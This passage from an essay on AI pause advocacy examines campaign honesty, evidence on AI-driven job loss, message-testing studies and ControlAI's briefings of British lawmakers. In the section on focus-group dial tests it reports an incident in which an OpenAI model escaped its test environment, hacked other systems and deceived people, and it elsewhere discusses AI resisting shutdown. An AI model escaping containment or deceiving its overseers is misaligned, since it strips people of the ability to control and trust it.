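An alliance between these two groups is fragile because they disagree about how capable AI is, and new models keep providing evidence on that question. A slogan such as "Stop AI" can hide the disagreement for a while, creating what rationalists call a conflationary alliance, but a sufficiently impressive model will expose it. Sceptics who objected that AI is useless may find a use for it and leave the campaign. Some will start to worry about extinction. Others will keep their objection because it never depended on the models being bad. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, write that the issue is not whether language models work but "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Benchmark results can't refute that objection, so allies who hold it are likely to stay longest.

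Winning over a valuable supporter can also cause trouble with potential allies who think AI is only hype. Senator Bernie Sanders, whom many opponents of AI companies admire, met Yudkowsky in February 2026 and later hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. The description of Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) called this the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism".

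If progress stalled for several years, advocates would have to explain themselves, especially those who had told crowds that disaster was two years away. The sceptics would have been right about the pace, and could fairly say that the campaign had helped AI companies oversell their products. An advocate can prepare for that by saying now that she doesn't know when dangerous AI will arrive.

The evidence of 2026 suggests the reverse is more likely. When a model does something frightening, a campaign that has left "glorified autocomplete" unchallenged will have to ask for emergency limits on something its own speakers called a toy. The advocate at the rally could avoid this by opening her speech with the disagreement. She could say that the last speaker thinks these machines will never amount to much and she thinks they might, but that neither of them wants this company to find out near the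 town.

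## Claims of mass job loss

An ally who says that AI will take everyone's job at least agrees with the pause advocate that AI could become powerful. Whether he is right depends on the date he has in mind, and speakers at rallies rarely give one. Suppose a copywriter who lost his job in the spring tells the crowd outside the planned data centre that AI is wiping out work all over the country. He could mean any of these:

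- AI has already destroyed many jobs.
- AI will destroy many jobs within a few years.
- AI systems that outperform people at everything would end most paid work.

The advocate can consistently believe that machines that can do any task would end most paid work while doubting that AI has cost many people their jobs so far. Even people who expect powerful AI disagree about the timetable. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) contrasts two of them. Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Altman of OpenAI has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

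### What has happened so far

If AI had already destroyed jobs on a large scale, US unemployment would probably be high. It fell to 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Brookings reported that the Budget Lab at Yale looked for a shift away from the occupations most at risk of automation in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found a broadly stable labour market.

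Announced job cuts are a less reliable guide. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 692,510 of them in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same period of 2025. Her employer, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, tracks layoff announcements and helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The fall is not strong evidence against mass job loss, because more than half of it came from the government, which had announced very large cuts in 2025, and technology companies announced 16% more cuts than the year before.

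Few workers report losing a job to AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement because of it. That 3% is fewer than 40 people, so a few mistaken answers could noticeably change the result. The survey also can't detect jobs that employers decided not to advertise, because workers don't know they missed out on them.

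That gap matters because the best evidence of harm concerns hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI (those in which AI can do many of the tasks) was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable shortfall.

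For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed occupations in November 2022, about 89 did in June 2026. In the less exposed occupations, the number rose from 100 to about 110. Eighty-nine is 19% less than 110, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Most of the adjustment also seems to have come from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. These figures don't support the claim that AI has put a fifth of young workers out of work, though a campaigner could easily present them that way.

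Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reached the same finding by a different method in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026). Unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), estimated that initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower for new graduates with the most exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

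Fairlie and Wu looked for a rise in unemployment among all recent graduates in summer 2026, when AI use at work might have become common enough to cause one. They found no significant increase over earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Official unemployment statistics leave out people who want a job but haven't searched for one in the past four weeks. Adding those people raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two points, but summer 2026 still did not stand out.

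These findings conflict less than they seem to. Graduates with the most exposed degrees can do badly while the average hardly moves, and a would-be analyst who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed. It is unclear how much of the young workers' trouble AI has caused. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of their study, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say that the gap persists when they leave out technology firms or allow for higher interest rates. They also say it appears mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll sample does.

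So the copywriter is wrong if he means that AI has already put a large part of the country out of work. He would have a good case if he said that young people are finding it harder to get into some office jobs and that AI is probably part of the reason. His account of his own dismissal may also be true.

### AI washing

A defender of the copywriter's broader claim can cite employers. Companies blamed AI for 112,713 of the US job cuts they announced up to July 2026, about 24% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's figures, puts the count at 142,393 by the end of November. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million US jobs. The count also relies on the reasons employers gave, which nobody checked.

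Employers have several motives for blaming layoffs on AI. The term "AI washing" once meant falsely claiming to use AI, but, as Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* explains, it now also means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. A company that cites AI sounds modern and avoids admitting that it made a mistake by hiring too many people during the pandemic. "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear," one expert, Cappelli, said in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*. In 2025 employers cited AI for more than 54,000 layoffs and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, a disparity that economists quoted in Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* found hard to believe.

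Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* that Altman has confirmed that some companies falsely blame layoffs on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen went further, saying that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that firms were cutting (quoted by Fairlie and Wu). If he were right, nearly every layoff that employers blamed on AI in 2025 would be AI washing. Both men have money in the industry and would prefer that the public not blame it for unemployment, so their word is no more reliable than the employers'. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the employers' claims are false.

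Some job losses are hard to classify even with all the facts. Zhao, another of CFO Brew's experts, thinks many companies cut staff in one part of the business to pay for AI in another. In one sense those workers lost their jobs because of AI, even though no machine does their work. A campaigner could truthfully say that the company chose to spend their wages on AI, but her audience would be mistaken if it took this to mean that AI now does their jobs.

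Announcements also obscure when jobs are lost. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than sixteen times as many as in October, although AI had not improved that much in a month. Much of the rise may have come from one company. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, and announced cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. Most of the people affected by such a plan would still have been at work when the figures came out. Yet Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a story credited to The Hill, stated, without any intent to deceive, that employers "shed 75,321 jobs" that month, when they had only announced that many cuts.

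Campaigners who repeat the figures give opponents an easy reply. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who opposes slowing AI down, argues in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that AI washing has produced exaggerated fears about employment, though he also says that job loss is a real problem. If a campaigner has relied on press releases, Ng can dismiss her evidence without discussing whether young people can find work.

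### The next few years

The forecast that AI will soon destroy many jobs is much harder to dismiss. The gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026. Models are also improving quickly, and the 27-hour tasks that METR reported are longer than most assignments a junior employee receives. Procter & Gamble's plan is a sign that employers outside the technology industry expect to need fewer people.

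*There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes two further signs reported by the *Financial Times*. The researcher Eric Basmajian calculated that productivity growth in information, professional services and finance, the heaviest users of AI, had risen from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022. A Goldman Sachs analysis found that unemployment was rising with exposure to AI in finance, telecommunications and administration, and not only in technology. But Basmajian thought AI had affected only about 15% of jobs so far. Productivity also rises when a company cuts staff for some other reason and keeps its output steady, so his figures don't show that AI made the cuts possible.

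Cappelli expects any replacement to be slow. He says people who predict huge losses know what AI could conceivably do but "have no idea what work looks like". In his view, a model that can do one task still can't do a whole job, and redesigning the job around it is messy and expensive. That was a reasonable summary of the past three years, but it is less reassuring about models that can work for a day without help, which may require less redesign of jobs. For now, though, Blumenfeld says employers' hiring plans for 2026 are up 36% on the previous year.

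Amodei's forecast allows up to five years, so nobody can call it wrong before 2030. An advocate could honestly tell a crowd that entry-level office work may shrink a great deal by then. If she said that it will, she would be claiming to know something that Amodei and Altman disagree about, even though both see unreleased models.

### Machines that can do everything

Labour statistics can't test what would happen if AI outperformed people at everything, because no such AI exists. The argument for mass job loss is that an employer who can buy better work for less money has no reason to hire a person, and if that is true of every kind of work, hardly anyone will have a job.

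Economists' standard reply is that people might keep jobs that machines could do better, as long as the machines had something more valuable to do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from surgery. But this argument depends on machines being scarce, as the surgeon's time is, and companies can build more machines. A person could then compete only by working for less than a machine costs to run, which might not be enough to live on. Some work would probably survive anyway because customers want a human priest or footballer, or because the law requires a human judge. The claim about "most" paid work therefore looks likely, but "all" is an exaggeration.

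The nearest thing to evidence is a simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), in which AI workers who cost 70% of a human wage competed for jobs in a model economy. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. Firms expanded from 250 positions to 312 and dismissed about 22 people in each run, 94% of whom found work again at some point. Even so, about 12 fewer people had jobs than in a run without AI. When the researchers in effect banned dismissals, the number of people with jobs was still 5 lower than without AI, because AI won openings that would otherwise have gone to people. That resembles what Brynjolfsson and Kaymak found among real workers. But people in the simulation still held about two-thirds of the jobs at the end, so it provides little evidence about a world in which machines are better at all of them.

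### Rewording a slogan

Others have sometimes attributed a message about jobs to pause campaigners who did not ask for it. When protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, AI-generated coverage showed a woman shouting into a megaphone in front of a banner that read "SAVE OUR JOBS". Transformer reported that the real signs were more obscure and that one just said "IT'S SMART ENOUGH".

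Suppose the advocate at the rally decides to talk about jobs. She is confident only that machines able to do everything would end most paid work. She thinks the evidence of layoffs is thin and has no firm view about 2030. She still paints AI IS TAKING OUR JOBS on a placard and stands next to the copywriter.

Her listeners will infer from the slogan that AI has already put a great many people out of work, which the evidence contradicts. They will also infer that the recent layoffs at the local insurance office were probably part of this, which nobody in the crowd can check, and that she came because she is worried about employment, which she knows is wrong. If a reporter challenges her, she can say that she meant a long process that has barely begun, and the slogan is true on that reading. But if she chose the words because listeners would draw these inferences, she is still deliberately misleading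 people in Saul's sense.

She could mislead them without a placard. If she followed the copywriter on stage and began, "And it's going to get much worse," she might honestly believe it. But "worse" implies that things are already bad, so she would be endorsing his account of the present without stating it.

A better placard would read: THEY'RE TRYING TO BUILD A MACHINE THAT CAN DO YOUR JOB. STOP THEM BEFORE THEY SUCCEED. OpenAI's charter describes the goal as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so she isn't inventing the ambition. "Trying" and "before they succeed" make clear that it hasn't happened yet. The new version still addresses the listener's livelihood and names somebody to be angry with. It also adds the demand she actually wants to make. It no longer suggests that the insurance office's layoffs prove her right, so she may lose some supporters, depending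 on how strongly messages about jobs move people.

A speech gives her room to say that young people are having more trouble getting into some office jobs, that AI may be part of the reason, and that she is more worried about what comes later. The copywriter needs no correction if he sticks to his own story. If he says that millions of people have lost their jobs to AI this year, she could tell him privately that the figures don't support it and offer him the ones on young workers instead.

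### From lost jobs to lost control

The advocate may hope that people who come to worry about jobs will go on to worry about losing control of AI. Transformer's essay on the safety movement supports this hope, describing loss of control and gradual disempowerment as "natural extensions" of job displacement and the concentration of power. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose their influence over society as AI takes over more of what they do, without any revolt by the machines. On this view, talking to people about their jobs leads to talking about existential risk.

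Alex McCoy of Humans First called jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres the "symptoms", and said the disease was a set of unaccountable billionaires trying to gather enormous power in their companies. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains existential risk to the public, said that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

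A commenter under the Transformer essay objected that unemployment and loss of control are separate problems. The commenter wrote that unemployment is a matter for governance, while loss of control means an AI acting against its overseers and is certainly not an extension of job displacement.

The commenter is right that mass job loss and loss of control over AI don't imply each other. Machines could put everyone out of work while remaining under their owners' control. And a model that was excellent at hacking but useless at nearly everything else might escape while nurses and electricians kept their jobs. McCoy's diagnosis doesn't connect the two problems, because a company that nobody can hold to account is a different danger from a machine that the company can't stop. A law that broke up the companies might solve the problem he describes without addressing the one the advocate fears.

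An advocate can still make an argument that starts from machines that can do everything. Such machines could do the work of the people who are supposed to monitor them and switch them off. That would show that AI could become powerful enough to take control, but the advocate would still have to argue that it might try to and that nobody knows how to prevent this. The argument for gradual disempowerment needs fewer steps. Governments listen to ordinary people partly because they need their labour and taxes, and because workers can strike. If nobody needed their work, ordinary people would lose much of that influence even if every machine followed its instructions. The commenter disputes only that gradual disempowerment is an extension of the concentration of power, not this link between job loss and lost influence.

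If the conversation starts from today's job market, however, job loss and loss of control are linked only by association. Slower hiring of junior analysts is no evidence that an AI would defy its makers, and a layoff that a company falsely blamed on AI is no evidence about AI at all. Both subjects make people uneasy about the same companies, which may well get them to listen, but the essay offers no evidence that they then change their minds about loss of control. Someone who began to worry about loss of control because she believed AI had already taken millions of jobs might reasonably stop worrying when she saw the unemployment figures.

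The commenter made the same mistake about dates in the other direction. The International Labour Organization estimated that more than 70% of jobs have no exposure to automation, and the commenter called this "ridiculous to anyone who takes ASI seriously". Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, may well threaten all those jobs one day, but that doesn't affect whether the estimate is right about today's technology.

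At the rally, the advocate could make the connection honestly in two sentences: "A machine that can do your job and everyone else's can also do the job of the person meant to switch it off. Nobody has built one yet, and we don't know how to make sure it would let us switch it off."

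## Choosing messages by what moves the public

How many supporters the campaign would lose by using an honest placard about jobs depends on which messages move people. Since 2025 several groups have tried to find out by showing people different messages about AI and asking which ones make them want to act. Extinction, the danger that brought many pause advocates into the campaign, came last in both main studies. Environmental harm, a subject on which pause advocates often think their allies are wrong, came first in the British study.

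### Jobs and children in the United States

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The survey took place on 20 and 21 October 2025 and included 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative, and which least likely. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas people rating messages out of ten can give them all an eight.

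Jobs ranked first of the six themes and children second. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method only ranks messages, so it can't show how many people any of them would persuade, for instance to sign a petition. Three messages per subject is also a small sample of what one could say. Mental health did badly largely because of a single message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the subject came out average. Trippenbach and colleagues think the subject mattered more than the phrasing, because jobs and children did well in every framing.

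They offer three reasons why extinction does so badly. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something nobody has experienced. The authors acknowledge that they took these ideas from research on other subjects and have no direct experiments on AI. The paper also reports that many people think extinction is unlikely, which is a simpler explanation. If listeners can't bear to think about extinction, a campaigner may have to talk about something else, but if they just don't believe her, she could try giving them better evidence.

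### Environmental harm in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wanted to measure action as well as opinion. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back projects, it planned to show separate groups different harms from AI, then record what people said they would do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition. Its March 2026 trial had 3,467 British participants and covered eleven harms. The researchers preregistered it, committing to a plan before they saw the results.

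The researchers summarised people's willingness to act in an index. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that they scaled the other scores against the highest one. If so, the 14 means that extinction did about a seventh as well as environmental harms on whatever the index combined, not that 14% of people would act. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, about 300 people read about each harm, which is enough to tell 100 from 14 but probably too few to separate harms with similar scores.

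| Theme | American test, October 2025 | British index, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | 1st of 6 | 58 |
| Children | 2nd of 6 | Not tested |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction | 6th of 6 | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation at the end of the survey. A signature is better evidence of support than a stated intention, but signing at that point takes very little effort, and someone who wants regulation may not want a pause.

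The two studies agree about extinction but seem to disagree about jobs, partly because the American test had no environmental theme to compare with jobs. It may also be that people don't always act on what worries them. People tend to raise job loss first when they talk about AI, yet it did much less than environmental harm to get British participants to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also saw signs of this in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

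In the British trial, angry people were more willing to act, but anxious people were not. Participants were also more willing to act on a harm that was already happening, or that affected other people they cared about. These are correlations, so making people angrier might not make them more willing to act. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, perhaps because a war helps people imagine how the deaths would happen. Advocates who want people to take extinction seriously might therefore do better to explain how it could happen than to keep mentioning it.

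The ranking may not last. Anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written answers during the week when it was widely reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing fake nude images of real people. A campaign that followed the index closely would have to change its subject whenever the news changed.

Smaller studies found similar results. Tabi Ward and her co-authors gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, and in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, they recommend stories with an identifiable victim over statistics. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors, negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulating AI and lowered support for subsidising it. Who delivered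 the message made little difference.

### Starting nearby and ending with catastrophe

These results support a case for leading with familiar harms. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians won't confront the AI companies unless voters care, and that voters rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. Years of publicity for extinction warnings haven't changed that. A campaign should therefore begin with what people already worry about and use their support to win laws that also help against larger dangers. For example, public anger about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help against a model that might escape human control.

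Environmentalists similarly made a global problem tangible by connecting it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* But that connection was physical, since car exhaust both pollutes the street and warms the planet. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's despair and a system that resists shutdown have less in common. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the public might be satisfied with age limits on chatbots, and that the wider benefits will come only if campaigners deliberately push for them.

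Some critics of the 2023 pause letter feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from everyday harms, which would give campaigners another reason to avoid the subject. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. An advocate can therefore mention extinction at a rally about electricity bills without fearing that her listeners will stop caring about their bills, though the two subjects might still compete for ministers' time and space on newspapers' front pages.

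Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some evidence on the order. The firm tested a script about AI risk on focus groups in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script argued that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident and many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible.

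Engagious recommends starting with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to the incident, catastrophe and finally laws. Its summary gives no sample size or scores, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. None of the six was a pause, which would cost far more and probably needs the stronger argument.

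Still, a speech in this order has an advantage unrelated to polling, because it tells listeners why the speaker came. They hear about their bills first, and three minutes later they hear about extinction, the speaker's greatest fear. Campaigners who cite the message tests as a reason never to mention extinction are drawing a stronger conclusion than Engagious did.

### The temptation

The British result could easily tempt a campaigner to repeat a false claim, which is worse than leaving something out. If environmental harm moves people seven times as much as extinction, she might think that the claim about dry taps is her most useful sentence and that dropping it over a decimal point would be self-indulgent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* openly made a more general version of this argument. The commenter thought the most politically effective message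 would be "anti-AI in general", because ordinary people don't share the futurist hopes of many who work on AI risk.

But the index's score of 100 is for a whole subject, which includes true complaints as well as false ones. Unpermitted gas turbines in Memphis are an environmental harm. They also fit the trial's findings about action better than the national water total does, because they are happening now, affect identifiable people and make listeners angry. To learn how much influence a campaign loses by being honest, researchers would have to test an accurate environmental message against an exaggerated one on the same subject. Without that test, campaigners can only guess that the exaggeration would win by a wide margin.

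Message testing can also push an honest campaign towards false claims without anyone deciding to lie. Suppose a campaign's staff write 18 messages, four of them exaggerated, and run a survey to find the best one. Exaggerations are often more striking than accurate statements, so the chance that one of the four wins is higher than 4 in 18. If one does win, the staff put it on every leaflet because it tested well. They can avoid this by checking the facts before the survey and testing only messages they are willing to defend. Checking afterwards is harder, because someone has to argue for dropping the message that tested best.

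### When a true message misleads

Choosing a message because it works isn't deceptive in itself. A doctor who wants a teenager to stop smoking may talk about money and bad breath because she has learned that teenagers ignore warnings about lung cancer. Her reasons are true and are good reasons to stop, and the teenager would not feel cheated to learn that she was mainly worried about cancer.

The advocate at the rally could lead with the environment by describing the turbines in Memphis and demanding that nobody run such turbines here without a permit. That would be as honest as the doctor's advice, provided she cares about clean air at all. But if she cited the dry taps in Newton County to get her listeners to blame the cooling of Meta's servers, she would be deliberately misleading them, no matter how well the story tested.

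She could also describe the turbines accurately and then ask the crowd to support a worldwide halt to training more powerful models. Her facts would be true, but they wouldn't support the demand. If a company fixed the turbine problem by buying cleaner power, she would want the halt just as much. She would be asking people to accept an argument she thinks is inadequate, because the one she believes tested badly. This deception is harder to spot than a false statistic, and it is probably the kind that message testing encourages most.

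ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, campaigned against deepfakes (fake images, video and audio of real people) before it concentrated on extinction. The campaign's page warned that anyone could make one from a single photo or ten seconds of someone's voice. In the comments on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), habryka called the campaign misleading because, he said, it cherry-picked statistics and made deepfakes sound like a much bigger problem than they are. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because its real aim was to slow AI down. He argued that if AI posed no existential risk, substantially regulating it because of deepfakes would obviously do more harm than good.

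Gabriel Alfour, who wrote the post and had accused insiders of lying by omission in 2023, denied that the campaign was misleading. He pointed out that deepfakes make fraud easier and that most people find sexual images made without consent abhorrent. He asked habryka how serious he thought ControlAI considered the problem, and which words on the page had overstated it. habryka had not quoted any. Judging from the thread alone, the charge of bad faith is only a suspicion, and many people who have never worried about extinction want strict laws on deepfakes.

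But campaigners should ask themselves habryka's question: would I still want this law, for the reason I am giving, if AI could never cause extinction? An advocate who would still want permits for gas turbines can honestly campaign for them. If she would oppose a ban on data centres were it not for the risk of extinction, she hides her deciding reason when she argues for the ban only on the grounds of air pollution. She can still make that argument, but she should give the other reason too.

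Trippenbach and colleagues recommend telling vivid stories of real harm, however common or rare the harm is. This technique deserves more suspicion than they give it. They cite the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, and observe that one teenager's suicide can lead the public to think such deaths are more common than they are. Even if such a story is true and worth telling, a campaign that tells it because people will overestimate the number of deaths is using it to spread a false belief. Giving the best available estimate of the number alongside the story would partly correct this, but might weaken the story's effect.

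### Ng's charge

Andrew Ng thinks searching for effective messages discredits the people who do it. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* he says he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their honesty. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He says a large study by a British group, evidently Social Change Lab, found that the extinction argument largely failed while arguments about warfare and the environment worked better. He therefore told his readers to expect a flood of messages on those subjects.

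The charge has some basis. Social Change Lab's proposal said it would test harms ranging from job losses to surveillance so that AI safety campaigners could use the results immediately. Its stated aim was to close a "mobilization gap" between public concern and public action. Someone who had already decided to fight AI could use such a study to choose which harms to talk about.

Earlier message testing was less open to the charge. Nik Samoylov, who founded the Campaign for AI Safety, announced in *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org* that he was testing messages for a handbook on communicating existential risk. He was looking for the clearest way to say what he believed, unlike the campaigner Ng has in mind, who is looking for something else to say. Companies also choose the messages they expect to work, as when an AI company advertises medical breakthroughs more than savings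 on wages. Ng's industry has far more money for market research than Samoylov, whose campaign account held about $2,000.

Ng says he considers the merits of an argument, but also asks whether the people making it are consistent or are promoting whatever might sway the public at that moment. The second question is a fair guide to how far to trust a campaigner, but it can't show that her argument is wrong. If she took up air pollution in Memphis after reading a poll, she could still be right about the pollution.

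He compares fear of AI to fear of nuclear power. He says oil companies encouraged the nuclear fear for years and that it led to millions of early deaths from the pollution of other fuels. Rudolf had used nuclear power to make a similar point to pause advocates, though he blamed environmentalists. If either account is right, a fear that spreads because it is useful to someone can do great damage long after its promoters have stopped promoting it.

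Ng's article also shows that a message strategy is hard to keep secret. Researchers publish their tests, opponents read them, and Ng has already told his followers what to expect. If a pause advocate suddenly starts talking about water, some people will suspect she chose the topic because it tested well. She can answer them easily if she has said all along that she fears losing control of AI and also objects to the turbines, but if she has hidden that fear, Ng's accusation will be true of her.

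### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI has tested the opposite approach on lawmakers. Alfour says many experts had advised it to talk about current issues, because politicians couldn't hear about extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who led many of the meetings, recalls showing a draft statement to MPs and their staff, who told her nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. At times she believed them. ControlAI kept the word, and by February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and reported 112 supporters.

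The total had reached 125 by 5 May, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Of the politicians they met who were not already supporters, nearly half signed afterwards. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who didn't, so the rate would presumably be lower if ControlAI briefed everyone.

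The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, and ControlAI gained them at about twice that rate. But the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI had about 46 after sixteen months. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a cause that was already popular. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the post, which discloses this and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money.

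The statement the lawmakers signed is milder than "AI may kill everyone". It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A signatory can agree that they said so without sharing their fear. The statement directly claims that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It also praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine. ControlAI was therefore candid about extinction but chose its wording carefully. This selective emphasis is harmless because the extinction warning comes first.

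A critic commenting on Alfour's post doubted that signing meant much. He counted 35 of the Commons' 650 MPs among the 112 supporters, and noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots that same month. He also looked up what five of the signatories had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four he found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, Grok and the climate impact of data centres. Some lawmakers who will sign a statement about extinction apparently prefer to talk to voters about more immediate problems.

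Some have gone much further. The former defence secretary Des Browne (2026) called for a ban in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, arguing that no state has an interest in a technology that could extinguish humanity. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be, and that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading the effort through ControlAI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, although such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. By September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers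 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

This record refutes the prediction that politicians would refuse to listen, but it is consistent with the message tests. A survey participant only reads a sentence or a short text, while a lawmaker meets two people who can answer her objections and then gets an easy way to help. Extinction may be a good subject for a conversation even if it is a poor slogan. This matters for the advocate at the rally, who has a few minutes on stage but could spend an hour talking to people afterwards.

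García Martínez also gives a practical reason to tell every audience the same thing. Lawmakers talk to one another, and once about 40 or 50 had signed, existing supporters began introducing their colleagues. That would have gone badly if campaigners had told Conservatives that the danger was China and Labour members that it was unemployment. She advises campaigners not to make arguments that others can't repeat. The advice also applies to a rally, because the residents who hear the advocate talk about bills may later watch her discuss extinction on a podcast.

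She acknowledges, however, that nearby harms helped her. Sexual deepfakes had become a real problem by the time she gave many of her briefings, and they led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate. ControlAI could benefit from this without pretending that deepfakes were its main concern.

Its results are less informative about how to build a mass movement. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and according to the outreach post, those emails produced perhaps 5 to 10 of the signatures. Nearly all the rest came from a handful of staff talking to one lawmaker at a time. Such briefings can win a debate in the House of Lords, but a government that has already rejected a ban will probably need to hear from a great many voters before it changes its mind, and staff can't brief most of those voters individually.

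## Arguments fitted to conservative and populist allies

García Martínez advises speakers to tell every audience the same thing, which is hard when an audience doesn't share their values. Most people who campaign on AI safety in the United States lean left, but from January 2025 Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. Passing a federal law soon after that required conservative votes.

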